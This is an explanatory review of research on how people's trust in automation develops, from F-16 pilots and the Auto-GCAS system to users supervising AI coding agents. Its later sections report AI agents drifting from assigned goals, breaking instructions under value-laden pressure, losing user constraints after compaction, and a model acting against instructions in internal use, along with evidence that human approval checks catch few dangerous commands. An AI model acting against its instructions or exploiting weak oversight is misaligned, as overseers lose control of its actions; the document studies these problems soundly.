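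*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation of the whole study, reports first-year results that seem less favourable. Trust varied widely and was "moderate at best". Pilots knew little about the system, and it confused many of them. Some units flew with it switched off. These results are compatible with the interviews, because moderate trust may be appropriate for a new system that has just produced a lot of errors.

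Pilots' trust after an error depended on what they thought had caused it. Ho and colleagues found that pilots tended to blame faults on hardware, and Lyons reports that technical information about the cause was important. A broken sensor affects one aircraft, so a pilot can reasonably keep trusting the system in others, but a software mistake could affect every aircraft that runs the software. Pilots who blame hardware for a software fault will keep trusting the system in situations where it is likely to fail again.

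The same distinction applies to the clerk with the invoice agent. If the agent misreads an invoice because the scanner was dirty, she can clean the scanner, but if the error comes from how the agent handles foreign currencies, every office using the same version may have the problem.

### How trust rose over three years

Lyons gives these figures for the three years:

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
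|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Level of trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. If so, about two-thirds of pilots still had not experienced one themselves in the third year, when trust was already very high, so they must have based their trust largely on other things.

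Stories about Auto GCAS saving pilots helped increase trust in it. The system had saved its first F-16, in Syria, by February 2015, and this save was already increasing trust in the first year. Lyons calls a student's rescue, recorded on video, the "tipping point" in the second year. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary". The student was probably the foreign trainee described in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, who lost consciousness in a turn and survived because the system recovered his aircraft. According to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, he recalled waking up to hear his instructor shouting at him to recover, and thinking at first that he was in bed.

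Stories let pilots learn from events that most of them will never experience. The models of trust discussed earlier mostly leave this out, since they update a person's trust from the successes and failures she sees herself. But rescue stories don't show how often the system should have acted and didn't, which a pilot also needs to know to judge its reliability. Even with no failures, a few rescues are weak evidence of high reliability. A system that worked in only 80% of emergencies would have a 41% chance of succeeding in the first four, which was the number of confirmed saves by 2017. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) later counted ten aircraft and eleven pilots saved since 2014, and a system with the same 80% success rate would still have an 11% chance of succeeding in its first ten emergencies.

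Pilots had much better evidence about false alarms, because every flight without interference was a small piece of evidence that the system wouldn't interfere. In the second year, pilots became increasingly concerned about a new kind of nuisance activation, but their trust still rose. By the third year, engineers had a fix on the way, and pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over the system. The errors had become part of the pilots' mental model of the system, which made the errors easier to tolerate.

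Training also helped. Instructors had pilots use PARS, a related function that lets pilots start the recovery themselves. This made the manoeuvre familiar, though it couldn't show them whether Auto-GCAS would detect a real emergency in time. Auto-GCAS also became part of the pilot curriculum.

The researchers gave their results to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so the pilots in later years were judging a somewhat different system. The changes were good for the pilots, but they make it difficult to say how much trust grew through experience alone.

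The mix of pilots answering the survey may also have changed. The number of respondents fell by 46% between the first year and the third. Lyons reports totals for each year, not changes in individual pilots' answers, so some of the increase could come from who took part. In an extreme example, if half of 142 pilots rate their trust at 3 out of 5 and the other half at 5, the average is 4. If 65 of the pilots who gave a 3 don't answer the later survey, the average rises to 4.8 without any pilot's trust changing. New pilots may also have replaced older ones, and the test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the younger "Nintendo" generation accepts automation more readily. Separating these effects from a real change of attitude would require repeated answers from the same pilots.

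Even so, many pilots probably did come to trust the system more. The interviews give plausible reasons for it, and a shift from widely varying views to almost universal trust is hard to explain by missing doubters alone. The final level of trust may or may not have been correct, since a pilot who trusts the system highly may know exactly when it won't save him, or may trust it because he has watched a thrilling video.

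### An aircraft that can fly without its pilot

The Auto-GCAS researchers asked pilots about their trust as the system entered service. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, instead used records that engineers had collected for other purposes. The aircraft was a small two-seater with software that let it taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself. A safety pilot on board could take over, or a pilot could supervise from the ground. The company Ribbit tested it for about 200 hours between 2021 and 2023.

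Three engineers and two test pilots later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from their own flights to estimate how much they had trusted the software at each moment, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely). They also estimated their trust threshold, the level of trust they needed to let the software continue. A person takes over if their threshold rises above their trust. This is much like Mayer and colleagues' rule that people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive.

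The threshold was low while the aircraft taxied, because it moved slowly and little could go wrong. It rose during takeoff, and the pilot kept his hand over the switch that disengaged the software. Just after the aircraft left the ground, a sudden downward movement of the nose made pilots trust the software less, even if the movement was safe. Once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, the threshold fell again. Landing required the most trust, since the aircraft had to lose energy and touch down precisely.

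Trust grew slowly during the cruise, where the software consistently held its course more precisely than the pilots did and gave a smoother ride. But on some flights, engineers needed the aircraft to oscillate so that they could measure its stability. The test pilots tolerated larger and faster oscillations when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew that the software had finer control. They may have felt safer with their own hands on the stick.

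Wang and colleagues interpreted these changes with three models of trust:

- The performance-process-purpose model looks at how well the system works, how it does so and what it is for.
- The dispositional-situational-learned model separates what a person brings to the flight from the present situation and from past experience.
- IMPACTS-H treats trust as a changing quantity and compares it with the threshold.

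The last of these explains why a pilot may let the software fly at cruising altitude but take over for the landing, even if he trusts it equally in both. While taxiing, a pilot sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked more gently than he liked. Wang and colleagues treat his impatience as a rise in the trust threshold. But if any reason for taking over can raise the threshold, the model can explain every intervention afterwards but predict none of them. Wang and colleagues accept that approaches based on such factors can't yet make detailed quantitative predictions.

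There are other reasons to be careful with these curves. The participants knew how each flight had ended when they estimated their trust. They based their estimates partly on when the pilot had disengaged the software and how he had held his hands, so the curves aren't independent evidence of why he did those things. Five of the seven authors worked for the company that made the software, which gave them excellent records but also an interest in the result.

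The published curves also cover single phases of flight, such as one takeoff or one landing. They show trust and its threshold changing within a flight, but do not compare a pilot's trust in 2021 with his trust in 2023. A company with several years of recordings could make that comparison, ideally by choosing similar landings from each year and hiding the dates from the raters. Hand positions would be especially useful, because if a pilot's hand moved away from the switch a little earlier each month, raters could see him relaxing before he mentioned it to anyone.

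### Measuring the same drivers before and after

Drivers of automated cars also have to take over at short notice. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues studied how drivers' trust changed across simulator experiments that gave them limited time to take over. The drivers answered 12 questions about their trust before and after the scenarios, and the researchers recorded reaction times, crashes and hard braking.

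Trust fell significantly among the drivers, while it rose among the F-16 pilots. An F-16 pilot could fly for months without an activation and hear mainly about the rescues, whereas the drivers repeatedly met situations that automation can't handle alone. This suggests that what happens while people use a system affects trust more than how long they use it. A driver who uses the same automation on an empty motorway for a year might come to trust it more and also become slower to take over.

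Comparing each driver with herself avoids the problem of different people answering different surveys. But simulated scenarios are much shorter than years of flying, so they can't show whether trust recovers over the following months or how monitoring changes once the automation becomes routine. A longer study would need to keep following drivers who stop using the automation. If the most worried drivers switch it off and leave the study, average trust will look higher because it no longer includes the people for whom the system worked worst.

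### One unreliable drone among reliable ones

Pilots may soon have to supervise several agents at once. The earlier experiment by de Visser, Momen and colleagues suggested that one faulty drone could make people check working ones more. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports a test of whether experienced pilots' distrust also spreads from one drone to others.

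Thirteen active and retired fighter pilots flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each one, they watched four drones for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one drone to attack a target on the ground. Four of the scenarios included one unreliable drone, and in the other two every drone worked perfectly. Each pilot therefore judged 24 drones, four of them unreliable.

The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did increase the pilots' workload. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported less workload. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no detectable difference.

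Experienced pilots may be better at telling which machine is at fault because they are used to monitoring several systems at once. The difference could also come from what the researchers measured. A pilot can trust three drones as much as before and still check them more often, because checking takes little effort and a missed error can be serious. The sample of 13 people is also too small to rule out a modest spread of distrust. A simple comparison of the same 13 people under two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The lead researcher, who had also studied Auto-GCAS, told Dolan that others needed to replicate the result.

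The pilots' ability to judge each drone separately would be less useful if the drones shared a fault. Suppose all four run the same software and one fails because of glare from the sea. The other three may fail in the same glare, so a pilot who keeps trusting them because they haven't failed yet is mistaking a shared weakness for an individual one. When agents are copies of each other, it is sensible to trust the rest somewhat less after one fails, and how much less depends on why it failed.

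### Real stakes, rare failures and narrow systems

Mistakes in the field can have serious consequences, whereas participants in laboratory experiments usually lose only a few points or cents. An F-16 pilot deciding whether to leave Auto-GCAS on must weigh the chance that it will take control during a mission against the loss of protection from a common cause of death. Such decisions are therefore better evidence of trust than answers from people with no experience of the system who are asked about a hypothetical one.

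Field studies are more realistic, but researchers have less choice about whom they study. Koltai and colleagues reached their test pilots through well-placed contacts, had to fit interviews around busy schedules and could not recruit the foreign pilots they wanted. Pilots who agree to talk may have stronger views than those who don't. Fighter pilots are also a highly selected group, with far more training in emergencies than most people who work with agents.

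A long field study can miss rare failures, just as a short experiment can. If a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 flights, only about two of 15 pilots who each fly 150 times a year would see one in that year, so researchers would learn more about how pilots expect to react than about how they actually react. The Auto-GCAS study was larger and collected more experiences, but by the third year most pilots still hadn't experienced an activation.

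The main limit on the comparison with AI agents is that these systems are narrow. Auto-GCAS does one job with one manoeuvre, and its designers could set its timing after flight tests. A pilot can learn nearly everything he needs to know about when it will act. An agent that answers customers, edits files and pays suppliers may be reliable at one of these tasks and poor at another, and its weak points can change after an update. The F-16 pilots took about three years to reach high trust in Auto-GCAS, even with a training curriculum, technical explanations and a network of colleagues who told each other about every rescue. An office clerk works with an agent that can fail in many more ways, and probably nobody tells her about the errors it makes for her colleagues.

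## Tests of how AI agents change and lose track during long work

Auto-GCAS flies the same recovery every time, but an agent built on a language model behaves less consistently. It may do worse late in a conversation than at the start, drift from its goal, lose track of an instruction or start reporting its work differently, and its supplier may replace the model it runs on. A person's understanding of the agent can then become wrong even though she has forgotten nothing. Researchers test for such changes by giving models the same work under different conditions, usually with a program simulating the user. The results become outdated quickly, and some of the best-known ones come from models that few people still use.

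### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People rarely say everything they want at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects models' performance. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A simulated user gave the model the general request first and then at most one further detail per message. The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. When all the pieces came in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the splitting had lost little information.

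The researchers ran every instruction ten times under each condition so they could measure two kinds of loss separately. A model's aptitude is its score in a very good run (the 90th percentile), and its unreliability is the gap between that score and its score in a very bad run (the 10th percentile). Aptitude fell by 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%. With changes of that size, a hypothetical model that scored 95 in good runs and 75 in bad ones would fall to about 80 and 37. The models tended to answer before they had all the details, fill the gaps with guesses, and keep relying on those guesses after the real details arrived.

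Those models are now outdated, but newer ones still show the effect. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the test on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instructions lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Luna by 0.137, that of Grok 4.5 by 0.164, and those of three older models by between 0.193 and 0.224. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest drop. A clerk who tested her invoice agent with carefully written requests, but now sends it one remark at a time, therefore probably overestimates its ability.

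Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the models haven't lost any ability. They attribute the breakdown to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model understands. The 95% figure supports this view, but that doesn't help the clerk much, because she needs the agent to do well when she talks to it in her usual way.

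Restating all the details of a task only partly makes up for having given them one at a time. Laban and colleagues found that, on four of their tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with the full instruction and 59 when the details came one by one. When the simulated user then repeated every detail in a final message, the score rose only to 77. The same details in a fresh conversation gave 91, so something in the earlier conversation was lowering the score.

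Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own earlier replies caused its failures. They replaced them all with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right and a wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so the success rate rose from 69% to 75%. The replacement helped most when the model had to call other software. It made results worse in coding, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful. Some of the failures would probably have become successes on a second try even without the replacement, since a model's answers vary from run to run.

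Tests in which the user reveals exactly one fact per message are artificial. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions instead, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. Its lead over the older GPT-4o shrank from 17.0 points to 8.8 by the third question. Follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, which would explain part of the fall. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), giving models retrieved documents improved their answers, but with every retrieval method tested, they still did worse when the question came in pieces.

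### Errors that build up in a document

Errors can also accumulate when an agent starts each job afresh, because its earlier mistakes remain in the work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to edit documents from 52 professional fields. The edits came in pairs, with the second meant to undo the first. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect pair of edits would leave the content unchanged, so any difference is damage. Each model went through ten pairs, always working on its own previous result. The table shows the percentage of content that survived for five of the models.

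| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

The last three, leading models in early 2026, lost a quarter of the content on average. Python code was the only kind of document that most of the 19 models kept nearly intact.

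Early results predict later ones poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 score about the same after two edits but end 16 points apart. If every pair of edits did as much damage as the first, about 41% of the document would survive with GPT 5 and 39% with Kimi. Both models preserve more than that, and Kimi preserves far more. In an office, people seem more likely to underestimate the later damage. A clerk might check the first edit or two, find almost everything in order and stop reading. Because the errors were sparse but severe, a quick look at a few later pages may not reveal them.

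Few offices would have a file completely reorganised 20 times without looking at it, so a loss this large may not be typical. The models also mostly worked without tools. When Laban and colleagues added basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, GPT 5.4 did slightly worse (68.3% instead of 71.5%). The researchers did not test a highly developed commercial agent.

### Departing from the goal

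An agent can keep its skills but start using them for a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had each of four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. Its standing instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards the other aim, though none contained an order to switch.

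The drift score is the share of the budget the model put into the right kind of stocks without pressure, minus the share it put there under pressure. If the two shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. When the goal was profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions added that this was the model's "one and only goal".

The models had more trouble when they had to return to their main goal after pursuing the other aim for a while. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Models were more likely to keep old stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. Meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so the length of the text alone didn't explain the drift. Arike and colleagues suspect that the models were copying the pattern of their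 own earlier actions, though they call part of their evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from small fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 quarters. GPT-4o mini, kept for comparison, still did. The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund and drift from its goal, and gave its transcript to the newer models, which took over for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

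Several of the other models identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it properly. In the 2025 experiment, models that had drifted also tended to state the wrong goal when asked, so asking could expose the problem. That check is now less useful, because the clerk may ask her agent what it is working towards, hear the correct answer, and still be wrong about the goal its actions serve.

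Menon and colleagues also changed the standing instructions partway through a run, from seeking profit to keeping emissions low. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Similarly, an agent in the clerk's office that has sent large invoices to the department head all morning might keep doing so after somebody changes the rule at noon. It is uncertain how far these results extend beyond the simulated fund. The researchers ran each test there only ten times, and the effect of taking over another model's transcript differed greatly between the fund and a simulated emergency room.

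A model that resists pressure in one job can give way in another. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal in the fund, but in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) it drifted more than the two other models towards values such as privacy and security when its instructions conflicted with them. All three coding agents broke their instructions more often under pressure that appealed to such values. The number of steps they had taken had a much less consistent effect, so running time is only a rough guide to how far an agent has drifted. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a long-running model had acted against instructions in internal use, outside any simulation.

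### What a summary leaves out

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context. When a long job fills the context, the agent replaces the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), Codex, Claude Code and most other popular coding agents build each new summary on the previous one. A detail lost from one summary is therefore missing from all later ones unless the agent finds it again. The agent also has to write each summary before it sees the next request. If each summary kept a random 95% of the details in the one before it, about 60% of the original details would remain after ten summaries. Real summaries presumably keep important details more often than that, provided the agent can identify them.

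*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after an agent's history is compacted into a summary, the agent can't tell a plan it wrote itself from an established fact. Suppose the invoice agent plans to treat unmarked invoices as domestic until the clerk answers a question about them. After a summary or two, the plan may look just like a rule she gave it. The paper surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents, and most ask for decisions and next steps, so summaries probably contain many such plans. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes another problem, in which coding agents have to spend time rediscovering what they had just learned because compaction compressed it along with everything else.

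It is less clear how much this harms the finished work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five compaction methods in four advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three sets of long technical tasks. No method consistently beat letting the model write its own summary, even when the agent saved its full history in a file. But the paper cites earlier findings that a user's constraints are often lost during compaction. Both can be true, because a program may pass all its tests after the agent that wrote it has lost the instruction to ask before deleting files.

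In such a case, the clerk is wrong about what the agent remembers. At nine o'clock she tells it to hold all invoices from one supplier, and at three she assumes it still has the instruction. The conversation on her screen may encourage this assumption, because she can scroll up to her message long after the agent has begun to work from a summary.

The agent's manner can also change. *ContextEcho* (2026) branched off from 57 long coding sessions, which users had agreed to share, at several points before and after compaction. In tests of 23 models, even some of the most advanced drifted from their usual way of addressing users. This matters because people use an agent's manner to judge its work. If a clerk has learned that the agent writes "please check" when it is unsure, and it stops doing so late in the day, she will assume it is sure.

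### Checking that the other side has understood

Shaikh and colleagues (2024) found that when language models wrote turns for existing dialogues, they took fewer steps than people to build common ground, such as asking for clarification. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues write in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (2026) that the models seemed to assume common ground already existed.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) turned a classic experiment on human conversation into a test for people and AI. One partner, the helper, sees a pattern of four puzzle pieces and types instructions. The other, the worker, follows them to rebuild the pattern from a set of 24 pieces, many of them similar. After a practice round, the partners solve four puzzles that all use the same four pieces, so they can agree on short names for them.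 Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as helper and half as worker. In half of the pairs, the helper could also see the worker's board.

The researchers recorded how often the final pattern was exactly right, how many words and messages the partners needed, and how they referred to the pieces. They also had another language model label each message as presenting a piece, asking for clarification, repairing a misunderstanding or accepting what the other partner had written.

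People paired with a GPT-4.1 helper solved more puzzles when the helper could see the board, as human pairs had in earlier research. But they didn't become more accurate from one puzzle to the next, whether or not the helper could see the board. Human helpers who could see the board used fewer words as they went on, while GPT-4.1 kept repeating full descriptions of the pieces. People adapted more than the model did, and some picked up the identification numbers it used for the pieces, presumably to make sure it understood them.

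The most worrying result is that pairs with GPT-4.1 and no view of the board made fewer clarifications and repairs than those with a view, and mostly just accepted each other's messages. Human pairs without a view had asked and explained more, to make up for what they couldn't see. In one game with GPT-4.1, a person asked the model whether a piece was in the right place. It replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. In another, the person had to repeat a correction in the next puzzle. It makes sense for people to stop asking after a few such exchanges.

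When people in a team ask each other fewer questions, it is often a good sign that they have come to understand each other. A clerk may likewise take her AI agent's "Done" as a sign that it understands her, although it shows only that the agent has accepted her message. She is then wrong about how the agent communicates and, if it also loses her corrections, about what it remembers.

Poelitz and colleagues stress that their findings apply to GPT-4.1, which was already an old model when they published. Only ten people took part in each combination of role and view, and the comparison with human pairs relies on earlier studies. People may also contribute to the problem. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less willing to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI.

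### What carries over to the next session

An agent starts a new session with what its model learned in training and whatever earlier sessions left in storage. Many agents also read a context file, which contains standing information about a project, such as its goals and rules. According to Lindley and colleagues, Gloaguen and colleagues found in 2026 that context files increased the cost of running agents and did not generally improve their success. The files add cost because they give the agent more text to process. The lack of benefit may mean that agents can often find the same information themselves.

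Context files can still be useful to a team despite that result. An agent can work out from past invoices how to code a new one, but it may need a context file to learn that the finance director now approves large sums. However, the result suggests the clerk shouldn't expect better work just because she has written everything down.

Lindley and colleagues observe that goals, plans and roles may stay in an agent's files while their significance for the work changes, and some teams have found their agents working from outdated goals. The clerk may wrongly think that her agent has kept something she mentioned only in conversation, or that it has dropped something it still reads every morning. Suppose that in May she has it record that one supplier's invoices must wait until a dispute is over. The dispute ends in June, but she forgets about the note and the agent keeps holding the invoices.

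### When the supplier changes the model

Successive versions of a model can differ in ways that a short trial doesn't reveal. In the document test by Laban and colleagues, GPT 5 and GPT 5.1 preserved 91.5% and 90.8% of the content after two edits, but 48.3% and 60.5% after 20. Someone who tried both versions on one small job would think nothing had changed, and their picture of the model's ability would be out of date even though the later version is better at long jobs. The averages also don't show whether the later version damages some documents that the earlier one handled well. Checking that would take a case-by-case comparison, like the compatibility measure for updates.

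Models also differ in whose instructions they follow. Menon and colleagues gave models standing instructions to maximise profit, followed by a user's message asking for low emissions. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the standing instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did not. An office can change the model behind its agent without changing the agent's name. If it switches from Claude to GPT, the clerk may find that corrections she types into the chat no longer override the standing rules. If it switches the other way, a casual remark may override a rule that the office meant to be permanent. In both cases, she is wrong about which goal the agent will follow when its instructions conflict.

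These experiments compare models in simulations and don't follow users through an update, so they can't show how soon people notice a change. But they are relevant when an office replaces its agent and gives the new one the old one's records. Newer models that kept to their goal when they started afresh picked up GPT-4o mini's drift from its transcript. A handover can therefore pass on bad habits along with useful knowledge. If the clerk's old agent had stopped checking tax codes, its successor might read months of records without those checks and skip them too.

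## Usage records and observations of people working with AI agents

People are more likely to notice that an agent has changed if they watch it closely. Companies that supply agents can partly track how closely users watch, because their software can log when a user approves or refuses an action or stops the agent. These logs cover hundreds of thousands of people at work, but they don't record what those people understood. To find that out, researchers have watched people use agents and followed a few teams for months.

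### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action. Users can let it run without asking and can interrupt it while it works.

People did more of both as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions behind them gave full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.)

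The most experienced users had used the agent heavily, but for less than five months. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions, so some of the apparent change may come from who stayed, as in the surveys of F-16 pilots' trust.

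### Overtrust or a different way of watching

The rise in automatic approval could mean that people come to overtrust the agent and stop checking after a few weeks without a disaster. Anthropic prefers the explanation that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

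The rise in interruptions is evidence against the simplest version of overtrust, since people who started the agent and walked away would interrupt it less. But it doesn't show that anybody became more watchful. People who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing its next request, while people who let it run have to interrupt it. Suppose that, regardless of experience, people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when they don't. If they let the agent run in 20% of turns, they interrupt 5% of turns overall (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21). If they let it run in 40%, they interrupt 9%. These invented rates reproduce Anthropic's figures exactly without anybody becoming more watchful. The real rates are probably closer together, in which case something else must explain part of the rise.

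Anthropic suggests two other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And because the agent asks for approval by default, some of the change may come from people gradually discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start. Turns may also get longer. If a new user's typical turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains ten, interruptions per 100 actions fall from 1 to 0.9. The technology site The Decoder reported the same results more sceptically, writing in a heading that experienced users don't step in much more often.

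Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than mistakes. Anthropic had Claude, the model behind the agent, sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

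However, people also correct agents in ways that a count of interruptions misses. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, about 69% of them with Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they objected to the agent's work after it had stopped, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Programmers who publish their sessions are early adopters and may be unusually careful. A language model did the classifying here too.

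Some of these users seem to have checked less than others. People kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote more than 99% of the code that went into a project, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. However, code from sessions the agent dominated introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as code from shared sessions. That makes better code a less convincing explanation, although people may also let the agent write nearly all the code on projects where security hardly matters.

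A person can also control an agent before it starts. One of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) blocked certain folders and commands. Somebody who does this can reasonably approve everything else automatically. Another practitioner said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. It also matters whether mistakes can be undone. Anthropic studied a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Approving every step is impractical when there are many, but complex work also gives an agent more ways to go wrong.

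Monitoring works only if people can recognise a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. They often missed the hidden defects but were still highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and some found evidence of the defect but misread it. The experiment distinguishes between how closely people think they are supervising, what they do to supervise, and whether this catches the error. Anthropic's logs of approvals and interruptions record only what people do to supervise.

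To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know how often the agent was about to do something wrong, and how often new and experienced users stopped it. The answer may also vary between users. If half of experienced users interrupted 18% of turns and the other half never did, the average would be 9%, even though the first half was monitoring the agent and the second half was possibly overtrusting it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that little is known about whether developers who grant an agent more autonomy approve its actions more carefully.

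### What happens when the agent asks

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. If only one request in 200 were harmful, a reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.5%. The comparison with plans is more informative, but it reflects more than attention. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and a user may reject it because she wants the work done differently. She usually has far fewer preferences about a single command.

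In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

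This fits earlier research, cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which found that people pay less attention to a security warning after seeing it repeatedly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people make routine decisions quickly and automatically, while effective oversight needs slow, deliberate thought. If the clerk's invoice agent asked her to approve each payment and she noticed 5% of the bad ones, 19 of every 20 bad payments would go through with her approval on record.

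The exact figures are uncertain. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command couldn't have harmed their own work. This may have made them less careful than people protecting their own files, or they may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomly chose when each tester saw that request. If quick, careless testers reached 50 requests more often than slow, careful ones, the fall would overstate the effect of repetition.

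Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in an announcement that the agent would soon stop asking for most approvals by default, and evidence that people are bad at reviewing requests supports that decision. It would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the test in people's own projects, although they would have to make sure that the dangerous command couldn't run.

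If the results hold up, the experienced users behind the earlier rise in automatic approval may have given up a check that was catching very little. But they may not be monitoring the agent well now, because a person who misses a dangerous command when the agent stops and asks about it may be no more likely to notice it scrolling past.

### What expertise adds

Someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions may still lack the knowledge to judge a statistical analysis she asks it for. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals whose experience of data science varied widely. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers at the same large technology company. They thought aloud while using the same coding agent for 30 minutes on a task that the company had once given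 to applicants for a data science job.

The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. As the instructions stated, the data didn't record who had left, so participants needed a stand-in for leaving. The agent tended to build one from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. For example, an agent might label people who send few emails as leavers, then predict who will leave from the number of emails they send. Its predictions would match its labels almost perfectly even though it had learned nothing about who leaves.

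Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this fault. None of those 11 participants noticed it, including four whose survey answers had placed them among the experts. Two designers finished every part of the task but couldn't answer any of the questions about what they had made.

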